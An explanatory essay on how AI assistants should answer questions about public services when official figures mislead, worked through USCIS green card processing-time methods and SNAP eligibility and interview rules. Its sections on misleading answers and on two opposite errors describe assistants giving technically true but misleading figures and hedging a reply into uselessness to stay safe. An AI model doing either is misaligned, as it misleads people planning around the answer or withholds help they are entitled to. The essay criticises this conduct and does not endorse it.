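# How AI assistants should answer when the official published answer misleads

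## Questions on which the official answer and the real one differ

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many of the questions they used to take to an advice bureau, a government phone line or a search engine. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) calls these "citizen queries", meaning questions about government policies and services that bear on the asker's own circumstances, from benefits and taxes to immigration. Most have an official answer, which is the figure or rule published by the responsible public body. Usually an assistant should pass that answer on, as it should when someone asks the fee for a passport.

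The official answer to a question can differ from what will happen to the person asking. The published text may be out of date, measure something other than what the person had in mind, or describe a rule that local offices apply differently. An assistant can then repeat the official answer, correct it, qualify it or say nothing, but it can't assume that any of these is safe.

### One question, three readings

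One example is "How long will my green card take?" A green card allows an immigrant to live and work permanently in the United States. People already in the country apply for one on Form I-485, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides the case. Someone who asks this question could want any of three things.

She might want the published figure. USCIS posts a processing time for each form and category. In late 2026, the posted time for an employment-based application at one of the local field offices that interview applicants was 21½ months, according to *I-485 Processing Time (Application to Register Permanent Residence or Adjust Status)*, a page on the legal website Border Crossing Law that reproduces USCIS data.

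She might want the rule or target for how long the process should take. The U.S. Code includes a non-binding "sense of Congress" that the government should finish an immigration benefit application within 180 days of filing. In 2022, USCIS announced an internal goal of six months for the I-485, according to the National Law Review's *USCIS Measures to Ease Processing Times* (2022).

Or she might want a forecast of her own wait, from the day she files to the day she gets a decision. Nobody publishes that number or knows exactly what it will be. The best anyone can offer is a range with rough odds, which will depend on her category, her nationality, her local office, whether an officer asks her for more documents, and what the federal government does in the meantime.

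So the six-month target, the posted figure of 21½ months, and a forecast that gives a range and what it depends on are all correct answers to the same question. A lawyer drafting a complaint about delay may well want the target, and a journalist may want the posted figure. But someone who writes "my green card" most likely wants the forecast, because they need to plan around the date.

### Accurate as a statement, misleading as a forecast

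USCIS's posted time is the time within which the agency completed 80% of the cases it decided in the past six months, as Border Crossing Law explains beside the figures that USCIS published on 20 November 2026. A posted time of 21½ months may be accurate for those cases. But because it describes only finished cases, it doesn't show that an applicant who filed last week has an 80% chance of a decision within 21½ months.

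It would be unfair to blame this on careless reading, because USCIS's May 2022 announcement, reprinted by LexisNexis (2022), described the posted times as the information people need to understand how long a form may take, and only then defined them as a percentile of completed cases. In DHS OIG's *USCIS Has Unclear Website Information and Unrealistic Time Goals* (2018), an audit by the inspector general of the agency's parent department, USCIS officials themselves say that customers take a posted date for "real time" information.

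An assistant that repeats the official figure can mislead the user in the same way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, rules out creating false impressions by any means, including "technically true statements". It does permit accurate answers within a framework that is obvious from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. "USCIS currently posts 21½ months" would be acceptable under this exception if the user had asked what USCIS posts. If she asked about her own case, she probably doesn't know that a framework is involved, and it is hard to see how the exception could cover the reply.

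### Why the official answer and the outcome come apart

Four different causes produce the gap.

- The figure measures something else. USCIS's percentile takes in every case the agency finished in the window, regardless of when people filed, as AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, explains. The size of the backlog (the cases received and not yet decided) is no substitute: it stood at 1,560,290 green card applications on 30 June 2026, but Rahman (2026), in *Map shows US green card backlog by state*, cautions that the count does not show how long anyone has been waiting.
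- The text states a target or a rule that practice does not follow, practice being what the offices do with real cases. The 180 days in the U.S. Code are one example. An unannounced hold is another, and Latin Times' *Trump Administration Secretly Paused Some Green Card Cases for Refugees and Asylees* (2026) describes one that covered more than 18,000 applications.
- The page is out of date. Esterline (2026), in *Legal Immigration in Numbers*, a June status update from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, had processing data for all USCIS forms only up to the previous December.
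- Policy has changed since the agency decided the cases it counted. A figure drawn from decisions made between May and October cannot reflect a rule that took effect in November.

The last of these did a lot of damage in 2026. On 21 May USCIS ordered its officers to treat green card applications made inside the country as "extraordinary discretionary relief", and a spokesman said that people in the US temporarily would have to go home to apply, except in extraordinary circumstances. *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* (Samson, 2026) reported that within days the Department of Homeland Security was insisting that the memo only restated existing law. In August, *US pauses immigrant visa applications worldwide amid Trump’s immigration crackdown* (The News International, 2026) reported that Washington had halted immigrant visa applications everywhere. The halt blocked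 anyone who had believed the first version and planned to apply from abroad.

USCIS had placed an indefinite hold on applications from nationals of 39 countries. A federal judge in Rhode Island found the hold unlawful in June, according to Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*. On 12 June the agency said it would comply while it considered its legal options (Marquez 2026, *USCIS Confirms End of Immigration Pause*). An assistant that described the hold correctly on 1 June could have been wrong if it gave the same description two weeks later.

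In April 2026, USCIS completed only 40% as many cases as in April 2025, across the form types it reported on. Esterline found that the number of cases pending for more than six months rose over that year from 3.6 million to 5.4 million. Border Crossing Law recorded that the posted time for one green card category, apparently the one for refugees, rose from 20½ months in December 2025 to 5½ years in December 2026. The earlier figure was a poor guide for a refugee who filed in December 2025, and the later one may be no better for a refugee who files today, since it also describes other people's finished cases.

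The right remedy depends on why the official answer is misleading. Fetching the page again helps only if the copy was stale. If the figure measures something other than what the user asked about, someone has to read the definition to find out. Neither step will reveal a hold that the agency has not announced.

### Calibration, hedge, abstention, deference

Four terms come up constantly in discussions of how an assistant should reply, and they are easy to run together.

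Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", though these bodies are usually the best source in their fields.

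A hedge tells the reader how uncertain a statement is or what it depends on. "Forty minutes to the airport, over an hour if it's raining" is a more useful hedge than "Traffic can vary" because it names a condition and gives a travel time for it.

Abstention means declining to give an answer. A pharmacist who looks at a mole, says she can't judge it and sends the customer to a doctor has abstained. Abstaining can be hard to distinguish from hedging. In their test of chatbots, Majithia and colleagues count an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, but they count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or gives "general or probable information" when the user wanted specifics. On a strict reading, an honest range for a green card wait could count as an abstention.

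Deference is adopting a source's answer because of who the source is. A traveller defers to the railway if her watch disagrees with the station clock and she goes by the clock without checking further. She is right to do so when her aim is to catch a train.

### Where an assistant's facts come from

An AI assistant gets its facts from training and retrieval. In training, developers feed the underlying language model an enormous body of text collected up to some end date, so anything that changed later is missing. A model whose training text ended in December 2025 could have learned the figure of 20½ months for refugees from that text, but not the later figure of 5½ years. In retrieval, software searches the web or a fixed set of documents when a question comes in, and the model writes its reply from the passages found.

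Both tend to favour the official page, though the evidence is uneven. To test the role of training data, the Open Data Institute, a British research body, used machine unlearning to remove the UK government's website, gov.uk, from what several models had learned. The models' inaccuracy rose by 42.6%, and in one test they misinformed users about who qualifies for Child Benefit. Official text is therefore an important source of what models know about public services, at least in Britain. The result doesn't settle how much influence that text has compared with everything else a model has read.

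Evidence is mixed on whether AI search cites government sites more often than ordinary search does. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches by American adults in March 2025, found that 6% of the links in AI-written summaries went to .gov sites, compared with 2% in the ordinary results. But *Answer Bubbles* (2026) puts government and institutional sources at roughly 7 to 9% in both AI and ordinary search, and in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) government sites make up 4.5% of citations. All of these counts cover many kinds of queries, including ones that rarely call for a government site, but the USCIS page is an obvious result for a question about green cards.

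How the model responds after finding the page, and perhaps a source that contradicts it, may matter more. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or company. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the models' choices. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers next, and private individuals and social media users last. Repeating a claim from a lower-ranked source could reverse the preference.

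Some designers want assistants to keep to the official text. The British government built *GOV.UK Chat* to answer only from GOV.UK content, not from the model's training data. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists strict adherence to the retrieved text among the measures of the assistant's quality.

Ranking government sources first is usually sensible, because people who post about their own immigration cases are often the very lucky or the very unlucky. But news of how cases are actually handled tends to come from lower-ranked sources. A records request by an advocacy group, the American Immigration Council, revealed the hold on refugees' and asylees' cases, and Latin Times then reported it. A model that always preferred the government's page would have kept quoting the posted processing time.

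### Two opposite errors

An assistant can fail the applicant by repeating the official figure as though it were a forecast. Suppose it tells her "about 21½ months" when she has an offer from another firm. Stevenson notes in *Green Card Backlog Could Be Eliminated Under Major Immigration Bill* that workers can face limits on changing jobs while they pursue permanent residence. So she asks the new employer to wait until month 22, signs a lease near the new office, and books a trip to see her parents in month 23. If the decision comes in month 40, she may lose the job, and she will have paid rent on a flat she didn't need. For nationals of the 39 countries under the hold, the delay is a result of policy rather than chance. IANS's *US senators challenge immigration freeze* (2026) describes stalled green cards and work permits, with families and employers left in limbo.

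The figure can also be too high. DHS OIG found that the Reno, Nevada, office finished interview cases in 184 days on average, while the website showed 518. An applicant there who trusted the website might have turned down a job she could have taken.

An assistant can also fail her by hedging until nothing useful is left, with a reply such as "Processing times vary widely and depend on many factors. Please check the USCIS website or consult an immigration attorney." This is true, but it doesn't help her decide about the lease. She may well go to the USCIS website, find 21½ months and make the same mistake of taking it for a forecast. Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to placate people or avoid controversy, and warns against assuming that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe.

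The Open Data Institute concluded that "no advice is better than bad advice" on citizen queries, after tests in which chatbots rarely admitted to not knowing something. That seems right for many questions. If an assistant is unsure who qualifies for Child Benefit, it can say so, and the user can find the rule on gov.uk. But the maxim depends on the user being able to find a correct answer somewhere. Majithia and colleagues assume this, since they treat the text on the government's website as the only authoritative truth. No website lists the date when a particular applicant will get her decision. If an assistant declines to estimate it, she has to make her own estimate, most likely from the posted processing time.

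## How published waiting times are calculated and why they mislead

USCIS has used three methods over the past decade to calculate the processing times it posts. Until 2018 it derived a figure from the number of cases waiting. It then used a range from recently decided cases, and in May 2022 it replaced the range with the present 80% figure, or 80th percentile. Applicants still saw a number of months or a date beside the name of an office, but its meaning changed each time. None of the three methods calculates how long someone who files today will wait.

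### Before 2018: a date worked out from pending cases

The Department of Homeland Security's *USCIS Processing Times Teleconference Recap* (2016) summarises a public call in April 2016 on which USCIS officials explained the agency's old measure, "cycle time". Cycle time was the number of active pending cases, expressed in months of new filings. An office with 30 pending cases and 10 new ones a month had a cycle time of three months. With the same 30 cases pending but 15 new ones a month, its cycle time was two months.

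If an office decides cases strictly in order and receives a steady 10 a month, its 30 pending cases must be the last three months' filings, so the case at the front of the queue is three months old. Cycle time then gives the age of the case the office is about to decide. That is a fair measure of how long the people at the front have waited, but it can be very different from how long the people at the back will wait.

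The website showed the result in months if an office was meeting its goal, and as a date if it wasn't. USCIS told the callers in 2016 that this date was the receipt date of the application then being processed. DHS OIG's 2018 audit found instead that USCIS calculated the date from the number of pending applications, and that it was unrelated to when the applications being processed had arrived. In September 2017, for example, a visitor to the website might have assumed from the calculated date that the St. Louis office had by the end of June reached the cases it received on 13 August 2016.

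The auditors also found that the posted date was already six weeks out of date when USCIS published it, because the agency needed that long to collect the data.

The American Immigration Council's *How USCIS Estimates Application and Petition Processing Times* gives a slightly different formula for cycle time, in which USCIS divided pending cases by the month's completions instead of its new filings. The department's version comes from USCIS officials and is probably the right one. The two formulas give the same answer when an office decides as many cases as it receives. They differ during a surge in filings, when dividing by completions gives a much better estimate of how long a new applicant will wait.

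### Why Reno looked slow

The best-known failure of the old method made an office look slower than it was. In fiscal year 2016, Reno's actual processing time was 184 days, but its posted time was 518 days. DHS OIG traced the gap to USCIS's decision to send Reno applications from other offices because it was quicker than the national average. The transfers raised Reno's count of pending cases, which the formula converted into a longer posted time. Senator Claire McCaskill, who had asked for the audit, had seen the posted figure and taken it as a sign of inefficiency.

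Suppose an office receives 100 cases a month and has 300 pending, so its cycle time is three months. Headquarters then sends it 1,200 cases from elsewhere. If those transfers don't count as new filings, the cycle time rises to 15 months. But if the office can decide 500 cases a month, it will finish all 1,500 in three months.

The official waiting time for Reno was nearly three times too high. The American Immigration Council's fact sheet opens with the more familiar complaint, that USCIS posts times far shorter than the real ones. An AI assistant trained on such complaints might learn to add a few months to any official figure, which would have made the Reno error worse.

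McCaskill had also named St. Louis as slow, and she was right about that office. It had lost half its immigration services officers at the start of fiscal year 2016, and both its real and posted completion times rose. Nobody could have told from the website alone that one office was struggling and the other was doing well.

The auditors also compared completion times with the agency's goal of 120 days, an internal target rather than a legal deadline. Between fiscal years 2011 and 2016, field offices met it for less than 3% of applications that needed an interview. Completion took just over seven months on average, and about 31% of applications took more than twice the goal. By May 2017, the average for that year had reached 282 days.

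DHS OIG thought the 120-day goal was unrealistic. The agency estimated that an application with an interview could go through in 90 days if nothing went wrong. But an officer who finds something missing can send a request for evidence. The applicant then has 87 to 98 days to reply, so a single request could push the case about 60 days past the goal. An assistant that answered "120 days" would have quoted an official number that fit almost nobody's case.

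USCIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations. It said it was testing a new method that would let it post figures within one or two weeks, and that it would watch the results for a year before deciding whether to change the goal.

### From 2018: percentiles of finished cases

USCIS began piloting the new method on 22 March 2018, two weeks after the audit came out. The pilot covered four forms, including the applications for green cards and citizenship. According to the American Immigration Council, USCIS took the cases it had completed in the previous month and posted a range. The low end was the time within which it had finished half of them (the median), and the high end was the time within which it had finished 93%.

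This fixed the fault that had affected Reno's figure, since a large number of transferred cases no longer raises the figure just by being pending. But the ranges were very wide. In July 2018 the posted time was 10.5 to 23.5 months for a family-based green card application at the Albuquerque office, and 10 to 31.5 months for an employment-based one at the California Service Center. For forms outside the pilot, USCIS said only that it would set the high end 30% above "current cycle times", and did not explain why it had chosen 30%.

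In May 2022 the agency replaced the range with a single 80th percentile, now calculated over the past six months. In its announcement, which LexisNexis' *USCIS Changes Processing Times Website* (2022) reprints, the agency said it made the change to simplify the information and help people estimate how long their own case was likely to take. It also said people should treat the times as "a reference point, rather than an absolute measure". The November 2026 figures that Border Crossing Law reproduces still follow this method, and they give two years for a family-based green card application at the Washington DC office.

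A posted time also covers only one form. A worker whose employer sponsors her usually needs an approved petition from the employer, on Form I-140, before USCIS can decide her green card application, Form I-485. The American Immigration Council points out that she has to add the posted times for both forms to get even a rough estimate. If she asks an assistant how long her green card will take and it looks up only the I-485, its answer will leave out part of her wait.

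USCIS kept using cycle time internally. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that in March 2022 USCIS set cycle time goals of two, three and six months for most major forms. The six-month target for green card applications, announced that year, seems to be one of them. If so, it was a target for the ratio of pending cases to new filings, not a promise that an applicant would have a decision in six months.

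### The separate threshold for asking about a late case

In 2023, at least, applicants often couldn't ask USCIS about a case that had run past the posted time, though they might have expected to. The agency posted the 80th percentile but accepted inquiries only about cases that had taken longer than 93% of recent completions. AILA's *Recommendations to USCIS on Publicly Posted Processing Times for Benefits Requests* (2023), a letter to the agency's director, quotes USCIS as saying it did this to "better manage our limited resources" by letting staff decide cases instead of answering questions about them.

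AILA's *Information Overload* describes a case from that year. Someone with a pending green card application had applied for a work permit at the Vermont Service Center on 3 October 2022. Twelve months later she had no decision, although the USCIS website listed 11.5 months as the time for completing 80% of similar cases. When she entered her receipt date, the website showed 21 November 2023, more than 13 months after filing, as the first date she could inquire. Another USCIS page listed a median of 5.5 months for the same kind of permit.

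The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. As AILA notes in its letter, the medians covered all USCIS offices and most of a fiscal year, while the 80th percentile covered one service centre over the last six months. Part of the gap between 5.5 and 11.5 exists because an 80th percentile is normally higher than a median, and part may be because Vermont was slow. But an assistant that found only one of the two pages could not have known that the figure on the other was about half or twice as large.

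### What the immigration lawyers objected to

AILA's letter welcomed much of the 2022 redesign and then made two complaints about the posted figure, which pull in opposite directions.

It argued first that the 80th percentile is too high to serve as an estimate. USCIS was posting 27.5 months for employment-based green card applications at its Nebraska centre, and by definition four out of five of the counted cases had taken less time than that. The posted figure would be the same whether most cases had taken 20 to 27 months or 6 to 18. The slowest cases may also be mainly those in which an officer sent a request for evidence, since the clock keeps running while the applicant prepares a reply. If so, the figure would be of little use to someone who filed a complete application.

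One counted case in five took longer than the 80th percentile, so AILA overstates a little when it says that this figure "necessarily represents significant and unusual delay". Someone who has to pick a date for giving up her flat may also prefer a cautious number to the median, which half of applicants exceed. But AILA's proposal would serve her too. It asked USCIS to post the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles together, so that people could see both the typical case and the spread.

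The second complaint is more fundamental because it applies to any percentile of past cases. AILA wrote that past performance is an unreliable guide to future waits when the calculation ignores how many cases are now in the queue. It gave the example of October 2020, when a change in the cut-off dates for employment-based green cards let a very large number of people apply at once. USCIS received a record number of applications in October and November, but the posted times stayed low because they came from cases decided before the surge. Within a few months, some of the new applications appeared overdue, and people sent inquiries about cases that were only waiting in the queue.

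USCIS does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. AILA's *Breaking Down Walls*, a policy brief written after January 2024, still asked the agency to tidy up its "confusing and sometimes conflicting" pages on processing times. The November 2026 figures still use the 80th percentile.

### An invented office

A hypothetical immigration office illustrates the effect that AILA describes. The office decides 1,000 cases a month, strictly in the order in which people filed them. It has also received 1,000 a month for a long time, so its backlog stays at 4,000 cases and everyone waits four months.

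Then filings rise to 1,500 a month, while the office still decides 1,000. The backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 9,000 after ten months.

At month 10, the present USCIS method uses the cases decided in the previous six months, from month 4 onward. A case decided at month 4 was filed just as the surge began, with 4,000 cases ahead of it, and took four months. A case decided at month 10 took six months, because the queue then holds 9,000 cases, which is six months of filings at 1,500 a month, so the case at the front was filed at month 4. Between those dates, the waits rise evenly from four months to six. The office posts the figure eighty per cent of the way from four to six, which is 5.6 months.

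A woman who files that day has 9,000 cases ahead of her. The office decides 1,000 a month, so she waits nine months. No one who files that day has any chance of a decision within 5.6 months, though it would be natural to read the posted figure as an 80% chance.

If decisions then stop completely for three months, because of a hold or a budget crisis, while 1,500 people a month keep filing, the backlog reaches 13,500 at month 13. The last six months now include only three months of decisions, made between months 7 and 10, on cases that had taken between five and six months. The 80th percentile of those times is 5.8 months, so the posted time has risen by only about six days despite the three-month stop.

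The table applies all three USCIS methods to this office. The last row assumes that decisions continue at 1,000 a month, or resume at that rate right after the pause.

| | Before the surge | Month 10 | Month 13, after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog (cases) | 4,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Cycle time: backlog ÷ monthly filings | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2018 method: 50th to 93rd percentile of the last month's decisions | 4 months | 5.8 to 6.0 months | nothing to count |
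| 2022 method: 80th percentile of six months' decisions | 4 months | 5.6 months | 5.8 months |
| Wait for someone who files now | 4 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |

All the methods give the same answer as long as nothing changes, which may be why their faults can go unnoticed for years. After the pause, the discredited cycle time is the most accurate, because it accounts for the size of the backlog. But at month 10 it is exactly six months, so the office would appear to be meeting a six-month goal when someone applying that day would wait nine months.

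*Interpreting the USCIS processing times report* (Lazicki, 2020) describes a USCIS page that gave another figure, the average age of all pending petitions. For the invented office at month 10, that would be three months, because the pending cases range evenly from brand new to six months old. The same office could therefore truthfully publish 3, 5.6 or 6 months on the same day, and none of these would be the new applicant's wait.

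### Estimating the wait from the backlog

The calculation that gave nine months is short enough for an assistant to do in its reply. If an office takes cases in order, it reaches a new applicant's case once it has decided all those ahead of hers:

expected wait in months = cases ahead ÷ cases decided per month

Someone who files today has the whole backlog ahead of her. People who file later go behind her, so the surge in filings won't lengthen her wait any further. Someone who filed earlier can take the backlog on the day she filed and subtract the decisions made since. A man who filed with the invented office at month 6 had 7,000 cases ahead of him. By month 10 the office has decided 4,000 of them, and he has three months left.

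AILA suggested a similar calculation that multiplies the average time it takes to complete a case by the number of cases ahead. The result depends on what "time to complete" means. If it means the interval between one decision and the next, which is a thousandth of a month in this office, the result is again nine months. If it means the average time from filing to decision, which is about five months, the result is 45,000 months. AILA acknowledged that a working method would be more complex than its outline.

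The estimate depends on USCIS taking cases in order, but the agency follows no strict order. It ranks cases by form type, legal requirements, workload and sometimes political directives, according to *USCIS Processing Times Explained 2026*, a guide from the law firm NNU Immigration. Suppose the invented office at month 10 starts to spend 400 of its 1,000 monthly decisions on new filings it has marked urgent. The ordinary queue then moves at 600 cases a month, and the applicant with 9,000 cases ahead of her waits 15 months instead of nine.

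Lazicki used the same arithmetic to show how far USCIS can stray from the order of filing when it decides Form I-526, the petition for immigrant investors. In late 2019 the agency's website implied that some of the petitions it had just decided dated from September 2015 or earlier. But since September 2015 the agency had decided far more petitions than were pending that month. If it had gone in order, it would have finished those pending petitions long before. By her count, a petition from September 2015 still waiting in October 2019 was more than 24,000 places out of order.

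The number of decisions per month can also change, which is probably the more common reason the estimate fails. According to Lazicki's figures, USCIS processed more than 15,000 investor petitions in fiscal year 2018 and ended the year with just over 14,000 pending. At that rate, the queue would have cleared in about eleven months. The agency then cut its output to 5,000 a year, at which the same queue would take nearly three years to clear.

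That was not an isolated case. GAO's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2021) estimated that the agency's pending caseload grew by 85% between fiscal years 2015 and 2020, although filings stayed between about 8 and 10 million a year until 2019. Officials blamed longer forms, more interviews, too few staff and the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS)*, a 2024 report for Congress, adds a hiring freeze from May 2020 to April 2021, after which the agency moved staff from one queue to another. To keep employment-based visas from going unused at the end of a fiscal year, it worked through 135,000 backlogged employment-based petitions, which delayed other applicants. *Green Card Processing Backlogs for Refugees and Asylees* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that the rate fell again in 2026, with a sharp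 drop in the share of green card applications completed.

In the invented office, the woman who filed at month 10 would have been told nine months, based on the backlog estimate. She will wait twelve because of the pause that began that day. No calculation possible at month 10 could have corrected the estimate, but it was still much closer than 5.6 months.

Some errors make the estimate too long. Applicants withdraw, move abroad or become eligible by another route, and an office can close these cases with little work. If a tenth of the 9,000 drop out before the office reaches them, the wait falls to about eight months. The pending count may also include cases wrongly recorded as open. After GAO's report, USCIS set up automated processes to close such cases in its systems.

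The count may also be the wrong one. Rahman reports that 618,097 of the roughly 1.56 million green card applications in the national backlog were humanitarian cases, such as those of refugees and people granted asylum. An engineer sponsored by her employer isn't queuing behind them in any simple sense, and dividing the national total by the national rate of decisions would give her an average across several queues, which may not match the wait in her own. Counts for individual offices can mislead too. Tampa had 46,609 pending applications and San Jose 23,633, but the wait in Tampa isn't necessarily twice as long, because Tampa may decide twice as many applications in the same time. Another 246,100 cases were at the Vermont Service Center, which handles applications from across the country.

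The word "backlog" can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service notes that USCIS uses it only for cases that have run past its processing times, not for every undecided case. In February 2024 the agency announced that it had cut its backlogs by 15% during fiscal year 2023. But it received 10.9 million filings that fiscal year and completed 10 million, so the total number of undecided cases almost certainly grew. An assistant that relied on the announcement to tell a new applicant that the queue was getting shorter would have misled her.

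Michigan Public (2026) reports a growing "frontlog" of unopened applications at USCIS. Lawyers said that most applications still come by mail, and the agency may not confirm receipt until it opens the envelope. If the official count leaves out unopened applications, the real queue is longer than the published one.

Because the backlog estimate can go wrong in so many ways, it works better as a check on the posted figure than as a replacement for it. If the two are close, the queue is probably stable and either figure can be used. When the posted figure is 5.6 months and the backlog estimate is nine, something has changed that the percentile doesn't yet reflect. An assistant that has both numbers can tell the user this. But to make the estimate, it needs a backlog for the right category and office, a recent rate of decisions, and some reason to think that the office decides cases roughly in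 the order it receives them.

### The cases that a percentile leaves out

USCIS can measure how long a case took only after deciding it. Any figure based on finished cases therefore omits the people who are still waiting, including those who have waited longest.

In the invented office at month 13, the oldest pending cases date from month 4. Everyone who filed between then and early in month 7 has already waited longer than the posted 5.8 months. These 4,800 people make up more than a third of the backlog, but none of them affects the figure. If the pause continued for two more months, they would all have waited two months longer, and the posted time would barely change. After six months without a decision, the office would have no decisions left to calculate it from.

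The published figure reflects the pause only after the office starts deciding cases again. Suppose decisions resume at month 13 at the old rate, starting with cases that have waited nine months. By month 14, the six-month window includes 2,000 decisions from before the pause and 1,000 from after it, and the 80th percentile rises from 5.8 months to 9.1. Anyone watching the website would conclude that processing had just broken down, even though it had recently resumed.

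Something like this may have happened with the investor petitions. A petition counted as late enough for an inquiry only if it was filed before a certain date, and in May 2019 that date suddenly moved back by two years. A petition filed in March 2016 was officially overdue in May 2018, within normal times in May 2019, and overdue again in May 2020. Lazicki suggests that either the date was a fiction meant to keep inquiries down, or USCIS had neglected its oldest petitions, which kept them out of the statistics, and the posted times shot up when it finally began to decide them. She leaves open which is right, but the second explanation doesn't require bad faith.

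The posted figure can also be too high. Suppose the office resumes work at month 13 with extra staff and decides 3,000 cases a month. By month 14 it has cut the backlog to 12,000, and someone who files then will wait four months. The posted figure is 8.7 months because it includes many old cases that sat through the pause. This is the same as Reno's error, even though the method was meant to correct it. A percentile of finished cases tends to be too low while a queue is growing and too high while it is shrinking, so an assistant needs to know which is happening before it can say whether the official figure is likely to be too low or too high.

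The standard statistical remedy for unfinished cases is to follow everyone who filed in a given month and record what share had a decision after six months, after twelve, and so on. Someone still waiting after eight months then counts as a wait of at least eight months instead of dropping out of the data. USCIS doesn't calculate its posted percentiles this way. Lazicki quotes its website as stating in 2020, "We cannot project how long it will take to complete a case filed today." Tracking cases by filing month wouldn't provide that projection either, but it would reveal a stalled queue much sooner. At month 13 in the invented office, it would show that the 1,500 people who filed between months 5 and 6 had all waited at least seven months without a decision.

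## When benefit and permit rules differ from office practice

An official waiting time can mislead because of how an agency calculates it, but a published rule more often misleads because the applicant can't see other rules that also apply. Someone who asks whether she qualifies for food assistance may find a correct statement of federal law, while her state applies a more generous limit and her local office has its own way of arranging the interview she needs. Legal deadlines can also mislead, because an office may routinely miss them or, in some systems, technically meet them by getting the applicant to agree to a later date.

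### The layers of a food assistance rule

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food. Under the basic test in federal law, a household's gross income (its income before deductions) can be no more than 130% of the federal poverty level. For a family of three, that was $34,645 a year, according to NCCP (2026), a presentation by the National Center for Children in Poverty. Most households can also have no more than $3,000 in assets in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. Households with an elderly or disabled member have a higher asset limit and don't have to meet the gross income test.

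States can loosen these tests through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. A household that qualifies for a benefit funded by Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme, can count as eligible for SNAP on that ground alone. The benefit need not be cash, and the state decides who qualifies for it. A state can therefore, in effect, raise SNAP's income limit to as much as 200% of the poverty level and drop the asset limit. CBPP's *SNAP’s “Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility” Supports Working Families*, an analysis from a think tank that defends the option, reports that 46 states have adopted it.

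States have many other choices. Food and Nutrition Administration (2025), a report by the federal agency that oversees SNAP, covers 28 options, waivers and demonstration projects across 53 state agencies (the District of Columbia, Guam and the US Virgin Islands each have one). A state may use some of them only in certain areas or for certain groups of people.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing* (2016), each state sets the office procedures that it thinks will serve households best. Counties or regions run SNAP in ten states, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models answer SNAP questions. Local offices in those states have more discretion over how they operate. How someone replaces a lost benefit card or reschedules a missed interview can depend on the particular office, and Vals AI found that models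 consistently struggled with such questions.

A federal web page gives the federal test. The state limits are public too, but someone who searches for "SNAP income limit" may never open the chart that lists them, the Food and Nutrition Administration's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026). The agency notes there that the state option cannot take eligibility away from anyone. An assistant that quotes the federal income limit as though it applied everywhere will therefore err only by telling some eligible people that they earn too much.

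### One household in two states

For example, a mother of two might earn $40,000 a year and have almost no savings. Based on NCCP's figure, the poverty level for a family of three is $26,650, so she earns about 150% of it. In a state that keeps the federal income limit, she earns over $5,000 too much, and the office will turn her down.

In Louisiana she would pass the income test. *SNAP Income Limits* (2025), a chapter of the state's policy manual, sets a limit of 200% for households covered by the broad-based option, which is $53,300 for her family. Her benefit might be small, since the office calculates it from her income after deductions for costs such as childcare. The different result comes entirely from the state's policy choice, not from a caseworker's leniency, because under the same manual a household one dollar over its limit is ineligible.

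The option may not last. CBPP expected the Trump administration to propose ending it, and about six million people would likely lose food assistance if it ended.

Suppose she then loses her job. Households with very little income and cash can get expedited service, which means benefits within seven days of applying. A worker has to interview her first, early enough to meet that deadline, as Food and Nutrition Administration's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* explains. How that happens varies by state:

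- In Massachusetts, if she doesn't have to come to the office, a case manager must phone her by the first working day after she files, under Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Expedited Service Processing Standards*. If the case manager can't reach her, a notice goes out by post on the same timetable.
- In North Carolina, staff had to try phoning anyone who had applied by mail or fax, according to NCDHHS's *FNS 415 Interviewing* (2021), part of the state health department's manual. If nobody answered, they sent a notice by the next day that set an interview within three calendar days. An applicant who didn't complete the interview within the seven days lost her right to expedited service.

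Losing that right doesn't end the application. Under a U.S. Department of Agriculture policy memo, a state can't give expedited service to someone it hasn't interviewed, so it processes her case within the normal 30 days. If the state calls to interview her while her phone is out of credit, she could wait an extra three weeks for help with food, although her finances haven't changed. Telling her "seven days" would have described the rule accurately but given her a poor estimate of her own wait.

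### How often offices meet the deadline

The 30-day limit applies in every state. The Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP* (2024), a federal guide for state agencies, presents the limit as a requirement and describes on-time approval as crucial to food security. States' performance still varies widely.

The Food and Nutrition Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Application Processing Timeliness* gives the share of applications that each of the 53 agencies processed on time, combining 30-day and seven-day cases. The median was 87%. Only Wisconsin, Idaho and Nevada reached 95%, and fourteen agencies were below 80%, including Florida at 79%, Tennessee at 69% and Georgia at 61%. New Mexico reached 92%. Its own goal was 95%, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report for FFY 2025*.

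Massachusetts, where the case manager has to phone by the next working day, processed 82% of its applications on time, compared with 92% in North Carolina. These rates don't show how either state handled its urgent cases, and the North Carolina manual dates from 2021. Still, anyone judging by the written procedures would probably have guessed that Massachusetts was faster.

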